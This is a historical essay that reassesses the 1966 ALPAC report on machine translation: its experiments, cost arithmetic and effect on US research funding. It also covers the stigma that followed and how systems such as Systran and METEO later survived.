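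For some sentences, the machine translation was more faithful than the human one. One Russian sentence means that far from all machines may be called automata. The published human translation, "each machine is far from being called an automaton", has a different meaning, though the students found it very easy to read (8.33). Program A produced "by far not every machine is called automatic machine", which the students rated 7.00 for intelligibility. When they saw the correct version, they found that it added much less to the machine sentence (2.00) than to the human one (5.67).

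Carroll's two scales agreed so closely on average that he thought intelligibility ratings alone would usually be enough, although he suggested keeping both as a precaution. Relying on intelligibility alone was reasonable in 1966, when a program that got the meaning wrong usually got the grammar wrong too. It would be a poor way to test a modern system, which can be fluent but wrong, as the human translator was in this example.

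The experiment clearly shows that people found the machine translations harder to understand, but it probably exaggerates how much harder they would have been in use. A specialist reading a whole article can often work out a strange phrase from the surrounding sentences or from an equation, whereas Carroll's raters saw each sentence alone, and he had left out sentences containing formulas or tables.

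### Reading whole articles

Other researchers tested whether people could learn what they needed from a translated article. Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, ran such a test at Bell Telephone Laboratories with IBM's translations from a Russian electrical engineering journal. Carroll objected that her method needed new questions for each translation, and that one set might be harder than another.

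Orr and Small (1967), in *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents*, avoided this by asking the same questions about the same articles in three versions. One was a human translation that an expert had checked, one was raw output from the Air Force's Mark II machine, and one was the same output after postediting. They gave 37 Russian articles in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering to 384 advanced graduate students in those fields. The students answered multiple-choice questions printed beside the text and could look back at it as they worked. These are the averages for physics:

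| | Human | Postedited | Raw machine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| Ten-minute periods needed | 8.7 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Correct answers per ten minutes | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

Working from a preliminary report of this study, ALPAC wrote that someone reading raw machine output in physics was 10 percent less accurate, 21 percent slower, and "had a comprehension level 29 ..." than someone reading a human translation. The last figure is misleading because it measures the drop in correct answers per ten minutes, which combines the other two losses (0.90 × 0.79 = 0.71). Students reading the machine output still answered 76 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for those reading the human translation.

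ALPAC's figures for earth sciences have a worse problem. It reported comprehension 25 percent lower for raw output and 23 percent lower for postedited output, which would mean editing made hardly any difference. The published figures are 32 and 15 percent, and multiplying ALPAC's own numbers for accuracy and speed gives results close to those.

The test probably understated how much information the machine translations lost. With four choices, a student who guesses every time will get about a quarter of the answers right, and a graduate student in physics may already know some of the others. Orr and Small did not report how students did without the articles.

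Orr and Small concluded that unedited output was "surprisingly good". Because postediting was expensive, they wanted someone to find out whether readers could learn to manage without it. ALPAC wrote that unedited output made "slow and painful reading". Both descriptions fit the data, because the students got most of the information but took longer to get it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the reader's time costs.

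### What a reader's time costs

ALPAC worked this out in an appendix, with a formula for the saving when people read raw machine output instead of a human translation:

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

S is the saving in dollars per thousand words. C_H and C_M are the costs of producing the human and machine translations. W is the cost of an hour of a reader's time, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours it takes to read a thousand words of the machine and human translations. Using a machine saves money once, when the translation is produced, but the extra time each reader spends on it offsets a little of that saving.

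JPRS charged $16 per thousand English words. A thousand Russian words become about 1,350 English ones, so C_H was $21.60. Typing the Russian, running the machine and typing the output came to $7.63. ALPAC put a reader's time at $10 an hour. The consultants Arthur D. Little had found that people read well-written English at 200 words a minute, or about 0.08 hours per thousand words. Carroll's raters had taken about twice as long over machine-translated sentences, so ALPAC set T_M at 0.16. This gives:

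S = 21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80N

The saving per thousand Russian words is $13.17 for a document with one reader and 37 cents with 17 readers, but with 18 it becomes a loss of 43 cents. One agency told ALPAC that it made 175 copies of about 90 percent of its translations. With 175 readers, the loss would be $126 per thousand words.

The doubled reading time is the least reliable number here. Carroll timed people reading and then rating sentences out of context, which isn't how an engineer reads a paper. If machine output adds only half as much reading time as assumed, each reader costs 40 cents and the limit rises to about 35 readers. In Orr and Small's tests, students needed 27 percent more time with machine output in physics and 15 percent more in electrical engineering. These figures probably understate the difference in reading time, because the students' times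 included answering questions, which were in ordinary English whichever translation they had.

ALPAC also made two mistakes that partly cancel out. It divided a salary of $12,000 by 220 working days and got $60 a day instead of $54.55, so an hour of a reader's time should have cost about $9.09. It also gave production costs per thousand Russian words but reading times per thousand English words, which understates reading time by about a quarter. Correcting both mistakes raises the cost per reader from 80 cents to 98. The table shows the number of readers at which the saving disappears.

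| Extra time to read machine output | With ALPAC's figures | With both mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ALPAC, from Carroll's raters) | 17.5 | 14 |
| 50% | 35 | 28 |
| 27% (Orr and Small, physics) | 64 | 52 |
| 15% (Orr and Small, electrical engineering) | 117 | 95 |

None of these reaches 175 readers. With that many, machine output would save money only if it took less than 10 percent longer to read. ALPAC's conclusion therefore holds for any document that 175 people read in full.

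But ALPAC's cost calculation assumed that everyone who received one of the 175 copies read every word, even though elsewhere in the report ALPAC worried about translations that nobody read and wanted research to guard against them. The assumption also contradicts the rest of the appendix. ALPAC had imagined an agency with 50 analysts who each read 1,000 words of Russian a day for 220 days a year. It put the total at 11 million words a year, which is right only if each document has one reader. On that basis, raw machine output would have saved the agency about $145,000 a year on words for which JPRS would have charged $237,600. ALPAC instead supposed that 90 percent of the words had 175 readers each, and calculated a loss of $1,257,597.

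ALPAC recognized that machine output could be economical for a document with one reader, but thought there would be too few such documents to justify a computer and its staff. It was probably right about a machine used for nothing else. Its figure of $7.63 left out overhead and the price of the equipment, and its formula did not include the cost of a reader's mistakes. Still, the calculation shows that cheap, bad translation could be worth having when one person wants to know roughly what a document is about, perhaps before paying for a proper translation.

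### Postediting and the editors' ranking

The Air Force had given up on raw output and postedited everything, so ALPAC also had to compare postedited translations with human ones. The Foreign Technology Division's postedited translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words. ALPAC wrote that JPRS could do the same work faster and "for less than half the price". This again confuses units, because the JPRS price of $16 is per thousand English words. That equals $21.60 per thousand Russian words, or 60 percent of the Air Force's cost. The gap was still large, and the true gap was larger because the Air Force figure left out overhead and the JPRS price included it.

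ALPAC asked 23 translators to translate one passage of *Machine and Thought* and to postedit a machine translation of another. On average they did both at the same speed, 8.7 words a minute. Eight found postediting harder than translating, eight found it easier, and most of the rest saw no difference. But the four fastest translators produced 34 percent less when they postedited, and the four slowest produced 37 percent more. So postediting could help an office with slow translators, but it would slow down fast ones.

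In the body of the report, ALPAC said that postediting took as long as translation, but that people were willing to do it for less money. It also printed a long complaint by R. T. Beyer, who had tried postediting and found that it took him at least as long as translating from scratch. Hutchins rightly objects that ALPAC stressed the negative side of an inconclusive study. Several of the translators had said that the machine's output helped them, especially with technical terms. ALPAC left this in the appendix, although it added in the main text that the Air Force's own staff postedited faster than they translated.

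The editors' ranking of translations is a clearer case of overstatement. ALPAC asked six science editors and the owner of a translation agency to rank ten translations, five from JPRS and five from the Foreign Technology Division, from best to worst as scientific writing. JPRS scored 2,350 points and the Division 1,500. In the main text, ALPAC stated that the editors had judged the JPRS translations better. It then wondered why the Air Force paid more for its own translations than "superior and prompter" ones from JPRS would cost.

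Carroll's statistics do not support so firm a statement. The editors agreed about these ten texts far more than chance would explain, but there were only five translations from each office to show whether JPRS translations were better in general. If the two offices produced work of the same quality, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 10 to 15 percent of the time. ALPAC says in its appendix that this is not enough to conclude with any confidence that the two sets differ, but leaves that out of the main text.

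The comparison also had problems that no statistic would fix. One of the five Air Force texts was a rough human draft rather than a machine translation. ALPAC had included it deliberately, and six of the seven judges put it last. Without it, the same test gives a probability of about 19 to 29 percent. The ten texts were also translations of ten different documents. The judges compared an Air Force translation about ruby lasers with a JPRS translation about preventing brucellosis, so they may have been ranking the authors or the subjects as well as the translations. In its own cost summary, ALPAC rated the quality of both JPRS work and postedited MT as "fair".

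ALPAC was less strict about evidence for methods it liked. The West German armed forces had a computer that printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document, in order of occurrence. In a trial, translators took 66 percent longer on average without the glossary and made a third fewer errors with it. This was promising, but the trial had only four translators, who were working from English into German. ALPAC nevertheless used the result to estimate the cost of translating 11 million words of Russian with machine aids, and rated the quality "excellent", while admitting that it did not know what such systems cost. A proper side-by-side trial of glossaries and postediting would have been fairer, and ALPAC did recommend one.

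### Other languages, and the future

Hutchins's broadest objection is that ALPAC considered only the American government's needs, and almost entirely Russian, while ignoring commerce and other language pairs. The committee could answer that its sponsors were three American agencies, which had paid for the translation of Russian and had not asked it to advise European companies.

That is a better defence of ALPAC's choice of evidence than of its conclusions. ALPAC's argument that English was the language of science, and that readers could learn Russian, did not apply to an organisation that had to publish the same document in several languages. ALPAC had studied one such organisation, the European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg, which translated into and out of French, German, Italian and Dutch. The head of its terminology office estimated that translators spent at least a quarter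 of their time looking for the right term. ALPAC admired the Community's computerised dictionary but did not ask whether such a place might one day need MT. It limited its finding about the supply of translators to translation into English, but a few pages later it wrote, without that limit, that "there is no emergency in the field of translation".

Hutchins objects to ALPAC's comparison of the 1954 Georgetown demonstration with four later systems, partly because the demonstration used hand-picked sentences. He also points out that only two of the later systems were in regular operation. The other two were experimental, and ALPAC did not tell its readers so.

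ALPAC had little evidence about whether MT was improving. Its tests measured what the systems could do in 1964 and 1965, and nobody had scored the same program on the same text in successive years. Carroll described the lowest-scoring of his three programs as an early attempt, and the other two scored nearly a point higher, but he gave no dates, so the scores can't be used to measure a trend. When ALPAC wrote that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", it was relying on the judgement of its members and witnesses, which turned out to be reasonable for the next few years. But because the statement appeared among experiments and cost tables, a reader could easily think that ALPAC had tested it.

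### The case for the committee

Even so, ALPAC's verdict on the systems of its day was sound. Its arithmetic errors went in both directions, and correcting them does not make the Air Force's postedited translations cheaper than those from JPRS. Raw output was hard to read, and the Air Force had found that readers were generally dissatisfied with it. Hutchins agrees that the quality was undoubtedly poor and did not appear to justify the funding MT had received.

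People with a stake in machine translation said much the same. Paul Garvin, who had written the rules for the 1954 demonstration and was by then at Bunker-Ramo, told the committee that he would not advise his company to set up a translation service using postedited MT. J. C. R. Licklider said the same about IBM. Only Gilbert King, who had built the Air Force's first machine, said that his company, Itek, planned to offer one.

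Yngve's opinion carries the most weight, because he planned to continue MT research at MIT and still agreed with Pierce that MT was probably uneconomical at the time. ALPAC also printed his prediction that MT would eventually save money, but he could not say when, and the committee had chosen a test that required early savings.

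## What happened to American research money after the report?

American funding for MT research began to fall before ALPAC reported, and the MT group that Winfred Lehmann headed at the University of Texas kept going until 1975. The usual account, though, is that ALPAC ended MT research in the United States. The linguist Martin Kay, who was at the RAND Corporation at the time, writes in *A Life of Language* that ALPAC thought the work should stop, "and stop it did". Lehmann (1989), in *Machine translation*, blames the National Academy of Sciences for killing research and funding "not only here but abroad as well".

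### Spending before the report

An appendix to the National Academy of Sciences report lists yearly MT spending by each of the armed services, along with NSF and CIA grants. The Air Force, the biggest sponsor, spent $1.5 million on MT in fiscal year 1959 and only $561,000 in 1962. Its spending jumped to just over $2 million in 1964, when its Mark II translating machine went into full operation, then dropped to $680,000 in 1965. So the Air Force had twice cut its MT spending by more than 60 percent before the report came out.

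Adding up the NSF's grants by date makes it possible to total all the agencies' funding for each of five years. Earlier years are harder to total because the Army and Navy figures combine several years. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and fiscal years end on 30 June.

| Fiscal year | Air Force | Army and Navy | NSF | CIA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 927 | 275 | 700 | 439 | 2,341 |
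| 1962 | 561 | 185 | 1,060 | 438 | 2,244 |
| 1963 | 600 | 305 | 1,212 | 250 | 2,367 |
| 1964 | 2,045 | 380 | 1,707 | 0 | 4,132 |
| 1965 | 680 | 325 | 538 | 0 | 1,543 |

(The CIA's last payment ran to March 1963, and the agency may have made it in the previous fiscal year.)

The agencies spent 63 percent less in 1965 than in 1964. The report can't have caused this, because Pierce did not submit it until August 1965, but the review may have contributed. The NSF made $1.3 million of its 1964 grants in June, two months after ALPAC first met. In the next twelve months it made only two grants, $294,000 to Victor Yngve, who had moved from MIT to the University of Chicago, and $244,000 to Wayne State University in Detroit. Officials may have been putting off renewals until they had the advice they were paying for. The June 1964 grants may also have covered more than a year's work, in which case some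 of the fall would only reflect when the grants were made.

According to the article on MT in the *Encyclopedia of Library and Information Science* (1975), the sponsors, led by the NSF, decided in 1963 or 1964 that their money had bought little of practical use. The grants don't quite fit this account, because the NSF awarded more for MT and related work in fiscal 1964 than in any other year, nearly all of it after its director had asked for the committee. If NSF officials had lost faith in MT, they were slow to act on it.

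Several of the best-known groups had stopped by then anyway. Most of the dates below come from Hutchins.

| Group | End of its MT research |
|---|---|
| University of Washington | 1962 |
| University of Michigan | 1962 |
| Georgetown University | No funding after 1963 |
| Harvard University | 1964, though some work seems to have gone on until 1966 |
| Wayne State University | 1972 |
| University of Texas | 1975, then revived in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens |
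| University of California, Berkeley (Chinese) | Still going when the *Encyclopedia* described it in 1975 |

The CIA's money for Georgetown ran out a year before ALPAC first met.

Hutchins's date for Harvard is doubtful. The NSF gave Harvard its largest single grant, $240,500, in June 1964. In Language Log's *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008), the linguist Mark Liberman recalls working part-time on an MT project there as an undergraduate in 1966, before the project ended. Hutchins may be dating the end of Harvard's attempt to build a translation system, which could have come some years before the funding ended. The *Encyclopedia* quotes a 1960s survey by the researcher Robert Simmons, who found that Harvard and MIT had turned to basic studies of the structure of language and thought of MT as a distant goal.

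### Was it really $20 million?

ALPAC's figure of $20 million covered "machine translation and closely related subjects", but later writers often dropped that qualification. In the *Encyclopedia*, for instance, the whole sum goes into "MT projects". Most of the difference between ALPAC's figure and Hutchins's lower estimate of $12–13 million comes from one uncertain number.

He first subtracts four items that he does not count as American MT research: $35,033 for three conferences, $59,000 for ALPAC itself, $101,250 for a research unit in Cambridge, England, and $1,362,200 for Zellig Harris's group at the University of Pennsylvania, which studied the structure of English. This lowers the total by less than $1.6 million, to about $18.2 million.

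The rest of the reduction comes from the Air Force. ALPAC gave only yearly totals for the Air Force's $9.6 million and did not name the recipients. Hutchins, using other evidence, suggests that as much as two thirds of this money may have gone on computer equipment. If the full two thirds did, research got $11.8 million in total. The figure is $12–13 million only if equipment took between 55 and 65 percent. If equipment took only a third, research got about $15 million.

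The Air Force bought the equipment to read Russian, so it belongs in any total of what the government spent in the hope of machine translation. But that money did not pay linguists and programmers, so Hutchins's figure is the better guide to how much research the sponsors funded. ALPAC made the return on research look somewhat worse than it was, though Hutchins agrees that the return was poor.

The Air Force's unusually large 1964 total probably includes a good deal of this equipment, which may also explain part of the fall in 1965. But even without the Air Force, spending fell by 59 percent.

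### Spending after the report

No comparable list seems to exist for the years after June 1965. According to the *Encyclopedia*, the Air Force was the only part of the government that still supported MT after the report, while Bunker-Ramo, IBM and RAND kept funding some work on a declining scale. The Air Force supported both a working translation system and research.

Much of the Air Force's money came through the Rome Air Development Center in New York State, where Zbigniew Pankowicz was in charge of MT. The *Encyclopedia* calls him the only official in an American sponsoring agency who stood firm in the "panic flight from MT". He accused ALPAC of relying on obsolete figures, concealing data that reflected well on MT and leaving out experts who disagreed. Other people were angry about the report too, but Pankowicz had a budget, and his office supported Lehmann's group at Texas, which was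 working on German, and the Chinese project at Berkeley. American MT research on any scale may have survived for another ten years largely because of his continued support.

The Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the Air Force's basic research office, also kept funding work on language. In *Information Sciences--1968* (1969), its summary of contracts active that year, 16 of the 66 pages of contracts cover language and linguistics. That shows an active programme, but page counts don't measure spending, and the work may not have been on translation.

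ALPAC probably prevented a recovery in funding, though it neither started the decline nor stopped all the research. Air Force spending had fallen sharply between 1959 and 1962 and then more than tripled in two years. Nothing like that happened again after 1966, and Hutchins dates the return of substantial government funding to about twenty years later. After the report, believing in MT was no longer enough for an official who wanted to support it, because he also had to explain why he was ignoring the National Academy of Sciences.

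### The advice to fund computational linguistics

ALPAC had recommended that the government keep funding language research, in two areas. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, including work on parsing (finding the grammatical structure of a sentence), sentence generation, meaning and statistics. It also included "experiments in translation, with machine aids or without", so an MT researcher could in principle have applied. ALPAC said the government should support linguistics "as science" and not judge it by any foreseeable contribution to practical translation. It wanted people who understood modern linguistics to choose the projects.

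The second area was improving translation itself. ALPAC listed nine kinds of work, including practical ways to measure quality, studies of why translations took so long, better reference books for translators, and checks on whether anyone read the results. It said it could not judge how much money this work needed.

ALPAC argued for computational linguistics on the grounds that MT research had already changed the study of language. Ten years earlier, it wrote, most linguists had believed that the sentences people ordinarily use are grammatically unambiguous. Then researchers gave computers reasonable grammars, had them list every structure the rules allowed, and found many that no reader had noticed. The *Encyclopedia* gives the example "Time flies". Most people read this as a remark about how quickly time passes, but if the next sentence is "You cannot", it becomes an instruction to time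 some insects. ALPAC compared the challenges of the new linguistics to those of particle physics, and noted that computers were much cheaper than accelerators.

When the Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy reviewed the report in March 1966, some people feared that officials who read it on its own would end support for computational linguistics as well as for MT. The committee asked Pierce for a short statement of what computational linguistics needed. Harvey Brooks, the committee's chairman, sent the statement to the Academy's president in a letter dated 27 July 1966, which the Academy printed at the front of the report.

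Pierce proposed that the NSF support four or five centres at $600,000 or $700,000 a year each, or $2.5–3 million in all. He wanted large centres because small experiments and "miniature models of language" had been seriously deceptive. He was presumably referring to demonstrations like the one in 1954. He included no money for practical applications.

Pierce was asking for about as much as all the agencies together had been spending each year on MT and related work in the early 1960s. The sum was one and a half times what the NSF had awarded in its best year, and about five times what it had awarded in the year before Pierce submitted the report. Brooks's endorsement was rather weak. He wrote that his committee had not compared the proposal with other NSF programmes, and that it was passing the statement on as information needed to put ALPAC's report in perspective.

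Later writers often left this out. Even Hutchins, in an article meant to remind people what ALPAC had written, lists the nine items on improving translation as its final recommendations and omits computational linguistics. He then explains the letter as an attempt to repair the report's supposed omission, and attributes it to Pierce instead of Brooks. Lehmann does not mention the recommendation. Liberman, who had lost his job when the Harvard project ended, wrote that he had forgotten the report's more positive message, if he had ever known it.

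### What the NSF did

No published data series seems to show what the NSF or anyone else spent on computational linguistics between 1967 and 1975. The best evidence comes from the NSF's annual reports and from people who worked in the field.

The NSF had supported MT through its Office of Science Information Services, which helped scientists find and use one another's results. In fiscal 1967, the year ALPAC's report came out, the NSF spent $10.7 million on scientific information, according to its *Seventeenth Annual Report for the Fiscal Year Ended June 30, 1967* (1968). It gave $7.7 million of this to scientific societies for their own information systems, such as a computerised register of chemical compounds. The societies' share had risen from 52 percent to 73 percent in a year. That left about $3 million for everything else, including libraries, a national register of research projects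 and translation services abroad, and Pierce's centres would have used nearly all of it.

The Center for Applied Linguistics did begin planning a national information system for linguists, starting with a catalogue of existing sources and a study of what users needed. But this was a service, and ALPAC had wanted research on language.

These figures show what the NSF was doing when the advice arrived, with only a few months left in the fiscal year to respond. Slocum writes in *Later Years* that the government afterwards cut or eliminated funding for language-processing research in general, although ALPAC had wanted to move money there. He took over the Texas project in 1979, so his account of the late 1960s is secondhand. But Sparck Jones (1994), who was already in the field at the time, agrees in *Natural Language Processing* that the report led to cuts even though ALPAC had recommended support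 for computational linguistics. Kay thinks the recommendation "almost got lost".

Still, research on computers and language continued. Sparck Jones describes a lively decade beginning in the late 1960s, when artificial intelligence researchers built programs that answered questions or followed instructions about a small subject. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, for example, took orders in English about toy blocks. The Defense Department's ARPA ran a large project on understanding speech. These researchers cared about meaning and knowledge of the world, which Bar-Hillel and Yngve had thought MT lacked. But many of them believed the linguistics of the day had nothing to offer, so they were not carrying out ALPAC's recommendation. This may also explain why Slocum remembers a famine while Sparck Jones remembers a period of confidence.

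### Why the new money didn't come

The most convincing explanation is that ALPAC's advice required some officials to stop spending and others to start. The Defense Department had supplied most of the money for MT because it wanted translations. Once ALPAC had told it that useful machine translation was not in prospect, it had little reason to pay for linguistics as a science. If the Air Force cancelled a contract, the money did not move to the NSF. The NSF would have had to fund the work from its own budget, through an office with other priorities, and nobody had compared the programme with the NSF's others. This explanation is partly a guess, since nobody has published the NSF's internal discussions.

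The timing was also bad for starting something new. NSF director Leland Haworth wrote in the 1967 report that other demands on the federal budget had forced "a leveling off" in support for science after more than a decade of rapid growth. But $3 million was less than 1 percent of the roughly $465 million the NSF awarded that year. The tight budget explains why computational linguistics would have had to displace other work, but not why it wasn't chosen over that work.

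The change in what the government wanted from science may have hurt more. The National Science Foundation's *Eighteenth Annual Report for the Fiscal Year Ended June 30, 1968* (1968) explains that a law of July 1968 allowed the NSF to support applied research, and that the NSF expected to use its new powers on the problems of modern society. The *Encyclopedia* describes a shift from basic to applied science over the following years, and quotes Herbert Simon's complaint that society wanted "a little knowledge and a lot of relevance". ALPAC had advised the government to support language research for its own sake rather than as a way to get translations, just as the argument for doing so was becoming less persuasive.

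Some officials may also have doubted that the advice was disinterested. David Hays of RAND, a member of ALPAC, was also president of the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics in 1964, the year the committee began work. Kay remembers a meeting in Hays's office at which the group chose the name "computational linguistics", partly with research grants in mind, and rejected "natural language processing" because it did not sound scientific enough. Kay links this choice to inside information about ALPAC's recommendation, but he was speaking about forty years later, and the association already had "computational linguistics" in its name when it began in 1962, two years before ALPAC started work. The *Encyclopedia* suggests that the committee gave up on MT and recommended the broader field to keep government money coming to linguists.

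People remembered the report as a verdict on MT with no positive advice, which may have made it harder for linguists to appeal to ALPAC later. This memory of the report can't explain what the NSF did at first, because Haworth had asked for the report himself and Brooks wanted the agency to see Pierce's statement.

### The stigma

Hutchins writes that for years an interest in MT was "something to keep quiet about". The association dropped machine translation from its name in 1968 and, according to the *Encyclopedia*, discontinued its journal two years later. Slocum had a good education in language processing but knew almost nothing about MT when Texas hired him to direct its project. When he presented his first MT paper at a conference in 1980, a married couple spent the whole question period screaming at him. He learned later that his colleagues blamed MT developers for the cuts to everyone's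 funding and treated them as "pariahs".

If Slocum is right, the cuts caused the stigma at first. The stigma then helped make the cuts last, because universities that ignored MT did not train people who might have applied for money to work on it. Sparck Jones thought the contempt unfair. She wrote that most of the early researchers were "neither crooks nor bozos" and had achieved more than people later believed.

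The bust led people to forget what the early researchers had learned. Lehmann complained that people credited MT's ideas to others or forgot them entirely. Erwin Reifler, for instance, had proposed treating each subject's vocabulary separately, and linguists later took up a similar idea when studying how language varies with its setting. Sparck Jones found that later researchers made little use of the early papers, which were hard to get hold of. At Texas, Slocum inherited a program of at least hundreds of thousands of lines that nobody could use, because it needed several hours alone on one of the university's largest computers and the university would no longer allow that. He threw it away and wrote a new one.

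### Did ALPAC back the wrong science?

A later criticism is that ALPAC's positive advice was wrong too. The committee was impressed by formal grammar, in which linguists write explicit rules for the structure of sentences, and expected progress to come from better rules and theories. The methods that eventually made MT work were statistical. They learn from large collections of text which words and phrases tend to go together and which translations people have used. Kenneth Church's *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2007) cites an analysis of thousands of computational linguistics papers that dates the field's turn to statistics to 1988, more than twenty years after ALPAC's report.

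The critics find this especially odd because Pierce worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where Claude Shannon had developed the statistical theory of communication. Warren Weaver had also suggested a statistical approach to translation in 1949. The discovery that so impressed ALPAC, that a grammar finds far too many structures for an ordinary sentence, could have led to the same approach. A program that lists ten possible structures needs some way to choose one, and counting which kinds appear most often in real text is an obvious method to try.

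This is a little unfair to ALPAC. It included statistics in its list of things to support and complained that linguists lacked good ways of handling large amounts of data. Pierce also argued that serious work required a large body of text as well as a large grammar and dictionary. But neither he nor the committee suggested that a program might learn to translate from such text, which would have been hard to try in 1966. The Air Force was producing large amounts of roughly the raw material that statistical methods need, Russian texts paired with corrected English translations. However, typists had to enter every word, and computers were slow and had very little storage.

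Kay rejects the criticism altogether. In his view, statistical methods are engineering, computational linguistics is a science, and good engineering needs good science. He imagines a passenger who asks whether a train goes to Perpignan and hears, "No, it stops in Béziers." To translate the reply into German, a translator has to know whether the train ends at Béziers or only pauses there, because German uses different verbs for the two. The conversation doesn't provide the answer, which depends on the railway map.

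He also appeals to Zipf's law, which says that a few words and constructions are extremely common and a huge number are rare. A program that handles the common ones will look wonderful at first, but new cases will keep turning up indefinitely. Kay means this as a warning to people who want programs to learn language from text. But it is at least as damaging to people who write rules, because they have to handle each rare case by hand, whereas a statistical program can learn many of them from more text. Kay was wrong on the practical question, since systems trained on enormous amounts of text now translate far better than any built from hand-written grammars, and have also learned a good deal of geography. Their success doesn't settle whether they explain anything about language, which he cared about more.

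The criticism is also not evidence that ALPAC delayed the better methods, because the NSF does not seem to have funded the large centres that would have pursued the recommended methods. The AI researchers who did get money in the 1970s also mostly wrote their rules by hand. Researchers took up formal grammar later, without ALPAC's help. Sparck Jones describes a period from the late 1970s to the late 1980s in which they combined new theories of grammar with logic and built powerful general-purpose programs for analysing sentences. By the time the best of these programs were ready, the field had begun to move to statistics.

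## Where did machine translation survive, and what carried it?

Machine translation survived after 1966 mostly where people needed foreign text quickly and would accept a rough translation. Hirst, in *Computational Linguistics*, records that funders ended projects in Europe and the Soviet Union as well as the United States. Boitet (1995), in *Factors for success (and failure) in Machine Translation*, thinks that interesting work in Britain and Japan died out because both countries depended on American opinion.

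Boitet, who worked in the machine translation group at Grenoble, sorts systems by who receives the output. "Watchers" want to know what a foreign text says, and prefer a poor translation to none. "Revisors" are professional translators who correct the machine's draft for publication. Systran, which the US Air Force and later the European Commission adopted, did well with watchers and very badly with revisors.

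### Systran

Peter Toma, a Hungarian emigrant who had worked on MT at Georgetown, wrote Systran. One of the four translations that ALPAC reprinted came from a company he had founded, and Hutchins presumes that Systran's forerunner produced it. When American money ran out, the German Research Foundation in Bonn paid Toma to continue. According to Pigott (1993), in *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992*, he had a working prototype by 1967 and finished testing it at the University of Bonn late in 1968. The Air Force installed Systran in 1969 by Pigott's account and 1970 by Hutchins's, and was still using it in 1993.

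The Air Force's readers wanted to know quickly what Soviet engineers were writing. Georgetown's own system served the same kind of readers at Ispra in Italy. Boitet reports that 92 percent of them were satisfied around 1970. He doesn't explain how this was measured, but the users were specialists who knew the subject and could often guess what the machine had got wrong.

Toma then found more customers. In 1973 NASA paid for a modest English–Russian version for the joint Apollo–Soyuz flight with the Soviet Union, although Zbigniew Pankowicz of the Air Force later said that nobody used MT on that project. General Motors of Canada supported an English–French version, and in 1975 Toma took it to the European Commission, the European Community's executive body, which had to work in six languages.

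Pigott was one of six translators the Commission assigned to Systran in February 1976. The other five saw no future in Systran and went back to ordinary translation after two months. Pigott stayed for 17 years and describes his main contribution as fighting for the system's survival, so he is not a neutral source. He remembers an early French sentence from the program that began with *sur l'autre main*, a word-for-word translation of "on the other hand" that means nothing in French.

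Systran had no grammar in the linguist's sense. Toma thought language processing had to adapt to what computers could do, so he and his successors wrote long sequences of tests and built very large dictionaries of words and phrases. By Pigott's estimate, over 40 percent of the words in a typical English sentence can be more than one part of speech. "Light", for example, can be a noun, a verb or an adjective. The programmers wrote several thousand lines of code for some of these choices. They found many of their rules by running real documents through the system. Translations improved considerably, for instance, once the team made the program treat a colon as the end of a sentence by default.

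Between 1976 and 1985 the Commission gave Toma's company nine contracts totaling $590,000. The full cost was much higher, because the Commission also paid its own staff and a contractor's team in Luxembourg, which had grown to 35 people by 1993. Boitet calls the period up to 1989 an enormous waste of manpower and money. The Commission wanted Systran to produce drafts for its translators, but most of them did not want the drafts. Consultants evaluated the system four times between 1976 and 1979 and concluded each time that development should continue, but translators came to see these studies as a way of forcing Systran on them.

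Outside users helped keep the project going. From 1982 a nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe used the system to translate French reports into English for its scientists. The centre scanned documents of up to 500 pages and had raw translations within hours or days, while human translators would have needed weeks or months. NATO joined in 1985. Pigott writes that the Commission sought these users partly because it needed them to justify further funding.

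In 1988 the Commission used Systran for about 2,000 of the million pages it translated. The next year, instead of full revision, which could take half an hour or more a page, it offered a light correction of about five minutes a page to people who mainly needed to know what a document said. Volume rose to 40,000 pages in a year, and by 1993 it was about 100,000 a year, judging from Pigott's monthly figures. The software had improved over the years, and electronic mail had made it easier to reach, but neither is likely to explain a twentyfold increase in one year. ALPAC's own appendix had found that raw machine output saved money on a document with one reader, which is much the same use that the Commission took 13 years to arrive at.

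### Weather bulletins

The Canadian government needed its weather bulletins in both English and French. Translators took several weeks to learn the work and found it so dull that they left as soon as they could. One of them asked TAUM, the MT group at the University of Montreal, for help. The group built a first version of the METEO system in little more than a year, and it went into regular service in 1976.

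The researchers began by studying the bulletins. Weather forecasters use a sublanguage, a form of English with a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, and METEO's grammar included categories such as "meteorological event" that would be useless anywhere else. Such texts lack most of the ambiguity that had defeated earlier systems. A "front" in a forecast is a weather front, never the front of a house. Like the 1954 demonstration, METEO needed only a small dictionary, but that was because forecasters already wrote within narrow limits, not because anyone had picked the text to suit the system.

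METEO was not good at first. Its output needed 40 editing operations per hundred words by Boitet's measure, which counts replacing a word as two operations. Two researchers left the university group to work on the system, and after several years of tuning the figure was below 5. By 1995 METEO was translating about 80,000 words a day in the two directions combined.

There was a great deal of text to translate, it was worthless within a day or so, and the translators were glad to give up the work. These conditions helped METEO as much as the narrow language did, and few other jobs shared them. Hutchins notes that researchers went on building sublanguage systems after METEO's success, but Boitet wrote in 1995 that nobody had found another sublanguage as favourable.

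### Good translations that nobody used

From 1977, TAUM worked on translating maintenance manuals for an aircraft, and the translations were very good. The project ended in 1981, and MT research in Canada stopped for four years. According to Boitet, the researchers had pursued quality by fitting the system to one small part of the manuals, the hydraulics of the landing gear, and then found it very hard to adapt to the rest. The dictionary was also too complicated, because its compilers had to specify changes to sentence structure as well as translations of words, which made each entry expensive. Boitet adds that the aircraft never came to Canada, so nobody needed the manuals in French. The first two problems would probably have been enough to end the project, since a manual for a whole aircraft covers far more topics than a weather bulletin.

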